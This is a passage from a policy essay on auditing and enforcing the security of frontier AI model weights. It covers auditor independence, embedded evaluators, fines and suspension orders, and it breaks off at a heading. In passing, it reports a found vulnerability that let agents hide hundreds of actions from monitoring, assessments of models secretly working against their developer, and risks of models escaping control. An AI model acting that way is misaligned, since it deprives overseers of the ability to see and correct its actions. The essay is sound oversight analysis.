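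Brundage and colleagues propose choosing each check according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. For the claim about copying, an auditor might study the approval process and interview staff once a year, because habits change slowly. Moving the weights to a new data center would trigger an extra inspection. Every day, a program would count the accounts that could copy the weights on their own and alert the auditor if it found any.

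The audit's conclusion would also come with conditions. If the company replaced its storage system, the favorable result would lapse until the auditor had examined the new one. A company that changes its software every day can't wait for an auditor each time, so somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new review. Changes to who can approve a transfer or where the weights are stored should count, but cosmetic changes to the customer website should not.

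A permanent connection between the developer's network and the auditor could give a spy another way in. One safeguard is a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. The developer could send out the daily count, but nobody could send commands back over the same line. An intruder already inside might still try to hide stolen data among the numbers, but a very low limit on the amount of data sent would make this slow.

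### What an audit cannot show

No audit can rule out an earlier theft of the weights. Suppose an employee copied them 14 months ago and the company keeps its access logs for only 12 months. The auditor could inspect every account and every remaining log and correctly conclude that no single employee can copy the weights now, even though a stolen copy already exists.

Longer records help only if they are complete, and a skilled intruder may alter the logs or use a route that never creates an entry. Brundage and colleagues give the example of somebody carrying the weights out of a data center on a USB stick, a small act that is hard to detect and could have enormous consequences. They suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal what a company has concealed, since a person may know about a theft that left no trace, though this would not help if only the thieves knew.

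Auditors can't predict what the company will do next month or how its staff will respond to an attack nobody has thought of. If the standard is too weak, a company can pass the audit honestly and still have its model stolen by a foreign intelligence service.

The public has long treated a clean financial audit as proof that there was no fraud, although auditors promise less than that. Security auditors could avoid some of this confusion by wording their reports carefully. An auditor can state that the company kept complete logs for 18 months, that the auditor checked them against a second set of records, and that they show no unexplained transfer of weights. But the auditor should refuse to sign a statement that no breach occurred.

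## Who may audit, and what keeps auditors independent

An auditor who finds an unguarded backup of the model weights has to decide how serious a failing it is. If the developer chose the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year, the auditor may lose a client by writing a harsh report. This can lead even an honest auditor to favor the client in many small judgments, such as how many accounts to check or whether a weakness is "material".

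A simple inequality shows what a government can change. Suppose future work from the client is worth V to the auditor, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing that work by p. A falsely favorable report would cost the auditor D if it came to light, and the chance of that is q. Leaving conscience aside, leniency pays when

pV > qD.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that V is $3 million, p is 50% and D is $10 million. Leniency is then profitable if q, the chance of exposure, is below 15%. A regulator can reduce p by choosing the auditor itself, raise q by checking the auditor's work, and raise D by giving auditors more to lose. An experiment in India tried all three at once.

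### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one would typically have cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

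Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to use private audit firms in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system and randomly selected the other 233 for a new one, which ran for two years from 2009:

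- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

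The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, while the repeat readings put 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. A made-up number in that band makes a plant look legal without making it look suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

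The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad firms with good ones. Some cheating continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of plants in the narrow band for particles, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are given less weight.

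The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped. But the researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and checks would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient firm.

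### What carries over to AI developers

Auditors in Gujarat invented readings even though they had to be certified, could keep a client only for a limited time, and risked removal for dishonesty. AI laws rely on similar safeguards. Illinois, for example, bans financial ties and result-based fees, but a developer there can still replace an auditor whose report it disliked.

Accurate reports reduced pollution because plant owners had reason to fear penalties. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once. If no authority acts on an accurate report of weaknesses in a developer's security, the developer has much less reason to fix them.

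Random assignment would be harder with a handful of developers than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If five developers shared three qualified auditors, each developer would know who might come next and could offer consulting work to all three, or jobs to their staff. A regulator that assigned auditors would therefore also have to ban them from other business with any developer, including those they were not currently checking.

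Security is also harder to measure than pollution. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading within days and compare the two numbers. Two honest teams of penetration testers may get different results because one thought of a better attack, so a disagreement would not prove that either had cheated. Paying auditors for each weakness they found would encourage them to report trivial ones. A regulator could still recheck the factual parts of an audit, such as whether the register of weights is complete and whether the auditor examined the accounts listed in the report. Rechecking would let a second team see the developer's defenses, so that team should be small.

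Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and it would be a mistake to expect an 80% improvement in AI audits. But auditors filed false reports because their income depended on pleasing the companies they checked and hardly anyone checked the auditors, and neither problem is peculiar to pollution or to India.

### Certifiers and planted flaws

Online shops that handle payment cards must pass regular security scans by approved companies. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested these companies. They built a shop with 35 types of security flaw that they could switch on and off, 29 of which a remote scan should have been able to check for. They bought scans from six services, which cost between $250 and $2,995 a year.

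All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. At least five of the six failed to follow the industry's own scanning guidelines. Some found a flaw that should have meant automatic failure, such as a database that anyone on the internet could reach, and issued the certificate anyway. The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them.

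A service that finds a disqualifying flaw and still issues a certificate seems to put its customer ahead of the standard, but one that misses the flaw may only have poor tools. General-purpose scanners, which aren't used to sell certificates, also missed most of the flaws in the shop's web application. Scans of a working shop also have to be gentle enough not to disrupt it. An AI auditor could likewise be independent and still fail to find the forgotten backup. The study covered only remote scans, so it doesn't show how well inspectors do on site visits, which the largest merchants receive.

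The method could help a regulator that oversees too few developers to compare hundreds of audits. The regulator could build a mock AI company with 20 known weaknesses, including a hidden copy of the weights and an account that can approve its own transfers. Firms would have to examine the mock company before auditing real developers, and a firm that found only eight of the 20 weaknesses would not be ready. With a developer's agreement, the regulator could also plant a harmless decoy in the developer's live systems and see whether the auditor reported it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper from 2012 that proposes a contract of this kind, under which the inspector's employer would secretly change something and check whether the inspector noticed.

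### Auditors hired by the company

The developer usually chooses and pays its auditor, within limits on who is eligible. California adopted detailed limits on September 9, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. Neither law requires an audit. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

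Auditors may not accept an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work, so a firm that designed a developer's access controls could not then audit them. They also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. The 12-month rule does not cover auditors who hope to work for the developer later. They could be barred only under the general ban on employment interests, which is harder to apply when the auditor has no job contract with the developer.

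Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. If a theft came to light long after a favorable audit, investigators could then see which systems the auditor had examined. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules from the register. But registration mostly requires submitting information, including the auditor's certifications and written procedures, and does not involve anything like the mock company test.

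The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has similar rules for its yearly compliance audits. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The bill doesn't separately require experience in computer security, so a firm experienced in testing chatbots might qualify to check how a developer protects its model weights.

Supporters of private auditing expect concern for reputation to help keep auditors honest. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers in Illinois and California, cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. Andersen's collapse came too late to prevent the fraud. The threat of collapse is also strongest for a firm with many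 clients who would leave after a scandal. An AI auditor that earned half its income from one developer might worry more about losing that client than about its reputation.

### Licensed verification organizations

A license lets the government judge an auditor's skill and independence before any company hires it. California's SB 813 creates a voluntary one. To be designated an independent verification organization, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks and then report every year on its methods, governance and funding. Executive Order N-9-26, which Governor Newsom signed on September 18, brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state now has until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for granting, suspending and ending a designation. In Virginia, a legislative commission is studying a similar license, and lawmakers could consider a bill early in 2027.

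The FRONTIER Act's federal license would be stricter. Applicants would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry as a whole, which would address the problem of three auditors all hoping for work from the same five developers. They would also have to submit their methods for approval. The Commerce Department would revoke the license of any auditor that lost its independence, departed from its approved plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or kept using obsolete methods.

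The organization would also risk losing its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This rule would raise D, the cost of a falsely favorable report. It might also lead verifiers to recommend every repair they could think of to avoid blame, and a developer given such a long list may overlook the most important repairs.

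Two other provisions would also discourage leniency. The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not bargain over the final text before officials saw it. The department could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, similar to the repeat readings in Gujarat. But the bill doesn't require the department to use this power, and random checks would deter leniency better than occasional checks after a scandal.

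The developer would still choose and hire its verifier. Congress could change this by letting the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. This would remove most of a verifier's financial reason to please the developer. At $1 million per assessment, two assessments a year for each of ten developers would cost $20 million a year, which is very little for companies with billions in revenue.

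### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the kind of access an employee has. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

OpenAI had already tried the idea on a small scale. From July 21 to August 11, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitored its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. An evaluator who could only use the finished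 product would have had little chance of finding that one.

The pilot's findings were strong, but its terms limited what the evaluators could make public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redacted material on their own. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

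On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
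- Goodfire will analyze models while they are training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This work could help contain agents, but none of the four assignments is to find out whether an employee or a spy could copy the weights.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This arrangement is better than the pilot, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a maintenance mode that skips the approval rules, Apollo would have to prove it existed or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so.

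Critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but Apollo disclosed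 this restriction in its own announcement.

The list of approved employees is the most worrying term for a security audit, because the person who knows about a forgotten backup may not be on it. OpenAI has some reason to be careful, since an evaluator could take secrets to a rival. A statute could set the terms instead of the developer. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would entitle verifiers to access all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work, and would let developers impose only narrow security rules.

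California may go in this direction. Newsom's order gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend, with national experts, whether verification organizations should work on site at frontier developers. Even with legal backing, auditors who share an office with a developer's staff for months can become friends with them, and may find it harder to write a report that embarrasses them. Replacing some of the auditors every few months would help, although each new auditor would need time to learn the systems.

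### Resident government examiners

The government could instead station its own staff at AI developers, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. The commission's resident inspectors can observe ordinary work without waiting for a scheduled visit. A resident examiner at an AI developer might watch a transfer of model weights and ask about an unexplained alert on the same day.

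Government examiners would not depend on the developer for income, and those with security clearances could use intelligence about foreign spies that a private auditor might never see. If they examined several developers, they could also recognize a weakness they had seen elsewhere. They would still need limits on taking jobs at the companies they examined, because a developer could pay far more than the government.

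Qualified people would be hard to find, and a resident examiner who could not follow the engineers' explanations would be easy to mislead. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in June 2026 by a former White House staffer, claims that nobody the author knew in the administration had any experience with frontier AI. It adds that senior officials dismissed a new head of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his hiring. This is one commentator's account, and staffing may have improved since.

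Political pressure also threatens auditors' independence. The government buys AI models and competes with China over them, so officials may want a favorable report on a supplier. They may also want a harsh report on a company that has criticized the president. A private auditor is less exposed to this pressure, unless the government can revoke its license without good cause. Fixed terms for examiners and a right to publish their main findings would give them some protection.

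| Design | Who chooses and pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-hired auditor | Developer | Quick to set up | A harsh report may cost the auditor a client |
| Licensed verification organization | Developer, unless the law provides otherwise | Government checks skill and independence first | Developer can still prefer the most lenient licensee |
| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the agreement or law | Sees daily work and internal systems | Under voluntary agreements, the developer controls access and publication |
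| Resident government examiner | Government | Doesn't need the developer's business | Scarce expertise and political pressure |

A government can combine these designs. Australia announced on November 10 that it would legislate to require frontier AI companies to maintain security controls and allow independent evaluation of their models. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law yet. In the United States, the regulator could assign most of the audit to licensed organizations, while a few officials with security clearances dealt with foreign intelligence threats and repeated a sample of the work.

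### How many people could do the work

An auditor of frontier AI security needs to know how developers train and copy models, may need a security clearance, and should have no financial ties to the industry. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed verification organizations. No organization has been licensed yet, because the federal license does not exist and California has not published its criteria.

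Each likely type of auditor has a weakness. Nonprofits such as METR know the models well but are small. Large accounting firms have experience with independence rules and internal controls but would have to hire people who understand model training. Security companies know how to break into networks, but some sell their services to developers, which can create a conflict of interest. For example, if Goodfire, which works for OpenAI, helped debug a training run and later audited the resulting model, it would be reviewing its own work, which AB 1405 forbids.

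Testing firms can create risks of their own. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at one firm, Irregular, led to AI incidents involving Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A license should therefore depend partly on how well the auditor contains the agents it tests.

Apollo's assessment gives a rough idea of the labor involved. It took six people four months, or two person-years. If a security audit took the same effort, auditing ten developers twice a year would need about 40 full-time auditors. If 600 people had the technical skills, a quarter of them had no ties to developers, and a tenth of that quarter had clearances (again, invented figures), only 15 people would meet all three conditions.

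However, not every member of a team needs a clearance. If one in five did, only eight of the 40 auditors would need one, and the pool would be large enough in theory. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting a verification organization hire specialist subcontractors, who would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules. The government could also sponsor clearances for promising auditors before the first audits were due.

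A lifetime ban on former employees serving as auditors would exclude many of the people who know where a developer is likely to keep extra copies of its model weights. Selling shares can remove an auditor's financial tie to the developer, and a waiting period can weaken ties from past employment. A current consulting contract threatens independence more directly, because the auditor could lose it the day after an unfavorable report.

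A shortage also affects the quality of the work. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones reports that the volume of material forced them to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If the agents had come from OpenAI, the investigators would also have had to worry about whether the company's models would report evidence against it.

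### Whether an audit should protect a company in court

If a thief steals a model from a developer that passed its audit and uses it in a cyberattack, the victims may sue the developer. A law could treat the audit as a complete defense, as one piece of evidence, or as irrelevant. California chose the second option in SB 813, which makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. According to a summary on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a point in the company's favor.

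The case for stronger protection is that it would encourage companies to undergo audits, especially where the law doesn't require them. An honest audit produces a written list of weaknesses, which a victim's lawyer could use against the company in court. Without some protection, a company might avoid audits or ask for a vague report. It also seems unfair to punish a company that met every requirement and fixed everything the auditor found.

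The argument against protecting audited companies from lawsuits is that it removes a reason to do more than the audit requires. It also makes a lenient auditor more valuable to a company, because passing the audit would bring legal immunity as well as a certificate.

The earlier example shows when a complete defense would help. If lawsuits would raise the company's loss from $2 billion to $10 billion, it spends $184 million a year on security and has a 0.5% chance of a breach. Suppose passing a voluntary audit would remove the whole threat of lawsuits.

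If meeting the audit standard costs $150 million, the company takes the audit, cuts its spending by $34 million and doubles the chance of a breach to 1%. If the standard costs $300 million, the company does better by skipping the audit and risking the lawsuits. The defense improves security only if the standard costs between about $184 million and $230 million, and a regulator would have trouble setting a standard within such a narrow range without knowing the company's private estimates.

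Compulsory audits weaken the case for a complete defense, because the government no longer has to give companies an incentive to take part. The fairness argument remains, but California's approach mostly addresses it, because a judge or jury can give much more credit to a company that passed a thorough audit of the system the thief attacked than to one whose audit covered a different data center.

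Auditors also want legal protection, and the FRONTIER Act would make licensed verification organizations immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assess. The only exception covers death or serious physical injury, and the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the organization caused it through willful misconduct. A hospital that lost $50 million because of a stolen model could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied about the developer's security.

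Some protection from liability makes sense, since a nonprofit with 30 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might refuse the work. But if verifiers had complete immunity for careless mistakes, they would risk little beyond their licenses and reputations, while developers would have reason to look for an easy verifier. Congress could instead cap a verifier's liability at, say, ten times its fee. A careless verifier would then risk $10 million on a $1 million assessment, an amount it could insure against but would not want to lose.

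## Penalties, suspension orders and their legal limits

An audit may show that 300 employees could copy a developer's best model, but the developer has little reason to fix the weakness if ignoring it is cheaper. Governments can change that with sanctions that range from a repair deadline to prison. Regulators usually threaten sanctions to get problems fixed. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries use their harshest sanctions sparingly, mostly against serious, repeated or willful violations.

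### Repair plans and fines

In the strictest regulatory model that Mitch and colleagues designed for AI, a developer that fails an audit first receives a corrective action plan. The developer might have 30 days to repair critical failings and 90 days for moderate ones. Officials check progress every month and can extend a deadline for good reason. A developer that completes the plan returns to good standing without a fine.

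A developer that misses its deadlines starts to pay. The researchers give these example amounts:

| Violation | Examples | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gaps in documents, late incident reports | $100,000 to $500,000 each |
| Significant | Repeated failure to install core controls | $500,000 to $10 million |
| Critical | Systemic failures, willful negligence | $10 million, then $5 million a day until repaired |

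To avoid crushing smaller companies, they suggest capping a developer's total fines at a share of its yearly revenue, such as 2%.

The lowest category seems too lenient on late reports. A company that hid a theft of its weights for a month might pay only $500,000, unless the regulator treated the delay as willful. Officials who don't know about a theft cannot warn other developers or look for the stolen copy, so a law should punish concealment more heavily than missing paperwork.

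### Whether the fine would deter

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue, and meeting the security standard would cost it $300 million. The 2% cap limits its fines to $400 million. A critical violation starts at $10 million, so the developer reaches the cap after 78 daily penalties of $5 million. If the regulator catches this kind of violation half the time, the expected fine is

0.5 × $400 million = $200 million.

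The developer saves $100 million on average by breaking the rule, so the fine alone does not deter it. For the fine to deter it, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed 75%. Better audits could raise that chance without any change to the fine.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on the cost of complying. In the earlier example, better security left the company only $147 million a year worse off. A $400 million fine would deter that company if the chance of getting caught were above about 37%.

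The repair plan creates a bigger problem than the cap. A developer could skip the $300 million of work, wait for an audit, and do the work only if the auditor found the violation. If it met the deadline, it would pay no fine. Its expected cost would be $150 million, half the cost of complying from the start. This would work for many changes to software and access rules, but not for a new data center, which nobody can build in 90 days. A regulator could remove the advantage by fining the developer for the time it was in violation before the audit, and waiving that fine if the developer had reported the violation itself.

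A cap of 2% of revenue also fails for a start-up that has $5 billion from investors and no sales, because the maximum fine would be zero. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act avoids this by setting the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The next table applies several rules to the developer with $20 billion in revenue. It assumes that one violation lasts a year and that the court or regulator imposes the maximum penalty.

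| Rule | Maximum | Fine for this developer | Expected fine if caught half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitch and colleagues' example | 2% of revenue | $400 million | $200 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $600 million | $300 million |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million | About $183 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat | $1 million | $500,000 |
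| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | $500,000 |

Even the EU's maximum fine only equals the $300 million cost of complying. The California and New York fines are far too small to influence a company of this size, although a court might count several violations, which would raise the total. These fines may still matter to a company that wants to avoid being sued by a state.

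The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets no cap on total penalties and counts each day of a violation as a separate violation. If an audit uncovered a violation that began 300 days earlier, the government could seek up to $300 million, even if the developer fixed it the next day. Developers would therefore have much less reason to wait for an auditor to find a violation before fixing it. State attorneys general who opted into the federal system could also sue.

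The bill allows fines for a developer that breaks its own safety framework, including the part on protecting weights. The largest developers could also be fined for refusing a verification organization access or misdescribing their repairs. But the bill does not expressly fine a developer for rejecting a repair the organization recommends. It leaves the Commerce Department to write rules on when repairs are mandatory, and without a firm rule, a developer could answer every report on time and change very little.

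In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed fines that are tied to global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework would also require a security program for model weights and training infrastructure (Quartz, 2026). If the first fine were 2% of revenue and the second 4%, for example, a developer that expected regular audits could not treat the fine as a fixed price for ignoring the rule.

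### What electricity companies pay

Maximum fines are a poor guide to what companies pay. One example is the American electricity grid, whose once-voluntary reliability rules became enforceable in June 2007 under a 2005 act that put the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in charge. The act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised the limit above $1.5 million.

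The industry's standards body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), proposes most of the fines. Three cases show their size:

- Florida Power & Light agreed in 2009 to a $25 million settlement over a blackout the year before. It could spend $5 million of this on improving its own reliability.
- In 2018, a utility agreed to pay $2.7 million after a contractor left data about more than 30,000 of its assets exposed on the internet for 70 days.
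- In 2019, a utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards. NERC withheld its name, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy.

The 2019 fine came to about $79,000 per violation. If each violation had lasted only one day, the original limit would have allowed a fine of $127 million. If the company was Duke, which had about $24.5 billion in revenue in 2018, the fine was about 0.04% of that revenue. At the same rate, the AI developer in the example would be fined about $8 million. Its expected fine would be about $4 million, while compliance would cost $300 million.

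Grid enforcement may still work despite these small fines, because many utilities can recover the cost of security from their customers through regulated prices and so have less to gain by breaking the rules. An AI developer has no such guarantee and would need a stronger incentive to comply. Legislators should judge an AI fine by the amount officials are likely to impose, which may be a small fraction of the maximum.

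### Publicity and lost contracts

Publicity can cost a company more than a fine if customers leave. The US health department, for example, lists breaches of medical data that affect more than 500 people on a website often called the "wall of shame". Mitch and colleagues found that publicity works best where trust is essential and customers or courts can also punish the company. The AI regulator they propose would publish a yearly list of developers that had failed to comply.

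Naming a company and its weakness before it has made repairs would help attackers. For this reason, the grid regulators decided in 2020 to stop publishing the details of cybersecurity violations, including the companies' names. This protected the utilities' networks but also removed most of the embarrassment of being penalized. An AI regulator could instead announce that a developer had missed a critical deadline and wait until after the re-test to explain what was wrong.

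Losing government work is a heavier sanction. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed for months about how the military could use the company's models, a dispute unrelated to security failings. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. His defense secretary moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

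Anthropic sued, alleging unlawful retaliation and arguing that the ban could cost it billions in revenue. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the ban in late March (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the Pentagon's label, although it thought the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). MeriTalk notes that the conflicting rulings could send the dispute to the Supreme Court.

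A government that cancels a developer's contracts over poor security could defend the decision more easily if it could point to a written standard, an auditor's finding and a missed deadline. Without them, the developer can plausibly claim that officials are punishing it for something else.

### Suspending training or release

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns about $55 million a day. If the government stopped all of the developer's sales, the lost revenue would exceed the $400 million cap on fines after eight days. Mitch and colleagues would reserve suspension for repeated or severe violations, and would let the regulator halt training or release until the developer had fixed critical failings.

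Suspension also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong. The Commerce Department's June export-control order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the resulting shutdown of two models frustrated cybersecurity and technology customers. They did not regain access until July 1 (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). A commentary from LawAI, a legal think tank, called the order a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that Congress urgently needed to replace it with a statute.

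The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close. The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request.

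A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until one was issued, it could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken provisional order could therefore keep a model offline for 45 days without ordinary court review, more than twice as long as the June restrictions lasted.

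Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared with members of Congress in the fall, would require a federal judge in Washington to approve any suspension, and only the Commerce Department could request one, as Baker Botts explains. There would have to be a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

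Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's June framework would have let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The draft seems narrower because it also requires the risk to be near.

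### Suspension for poor security

Suppose an auditor finds that 300 employees could copy a model that can help someone design a pathogen, but there have been no known attempts to steal it. Could the government suspend work on the model until the developer fixed the problem?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the way a developer stores a model might create an imminent catastrophic risk even if any harm is a year away. The bill says that a catastrophic risk can arise from how a model is stored, and it defines an imminent one as "present or impending". The government could argue that the risk is present today. The developer would reply that every existing risk is present, so this reading would make the word "imminent" meaningless. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a judge would settle the question.

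The government would also have to connect the weak storage to a disaster. Losing a model worth $50 billion would not be enough, because the damage must come from something the model does or helps someone do. If the government made that connection, it could tailor the order to the weakness, because the bill allows a suspension that depends on "specified safeguards or security measures". For example, the secretary could stop internal use of the model only until the developer required two people to approve every copy.

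Anthropic's draft would be much harder to use. Theft is not on its list of dangers, and the department would have to persuade a judge that an attack with a stolen copy was near even if it knew of no thief. Stopping customers from using a model also would not protect the model file. The draft fits runaway agents better, because escape from the developer's control is on the list, but the $1 billion damage threshold is high. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading developers recently disclosed caused damage on that scale.

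The FRONTIER Act has a more promising tool for ordinary security failings. The attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to follow its own framework, without having to show that a disaster was close. The order would work only if the commitments in the framework were specific enough to enforce.

The EU has more freedom over when it can act. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, even if harm is not imminent. But this power applies to models on the market, so it would not protect an unreleased model on a research server.

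A law on weight security should therefore include a smaller power that regulators can use even when disaster is not imminent. A regulator could bar a developer from copying weights to a data center that had failed its audit, or from starting a larger training run, until it passed a re-test. Customers could keep using existing models in the meantime. Officials would be more willing to use this power than to shut down a company, which would make the threat more credible.

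### Criminal charges

The FRONTIER Act would allow prison sentences only for people who willfully violate an emergency order or direct others to do so. They could face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, while the company could owe up to $10 million a day in civil penalties. Poor security alone would not be a crime. By contrast, a person who intentionally mishandles classified information can go to prison without having defied any order.

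The bill's narrow approach makes sense for AI security because an engineer who feared prison for an honest mistake would have good reason not to tell an auditor about the maintenance mode that skips approvals. But federal law already makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. A manager who told the regulator that no backup existed, knowing that one did, could face up to five years in prison.

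### Inspections without a warrant

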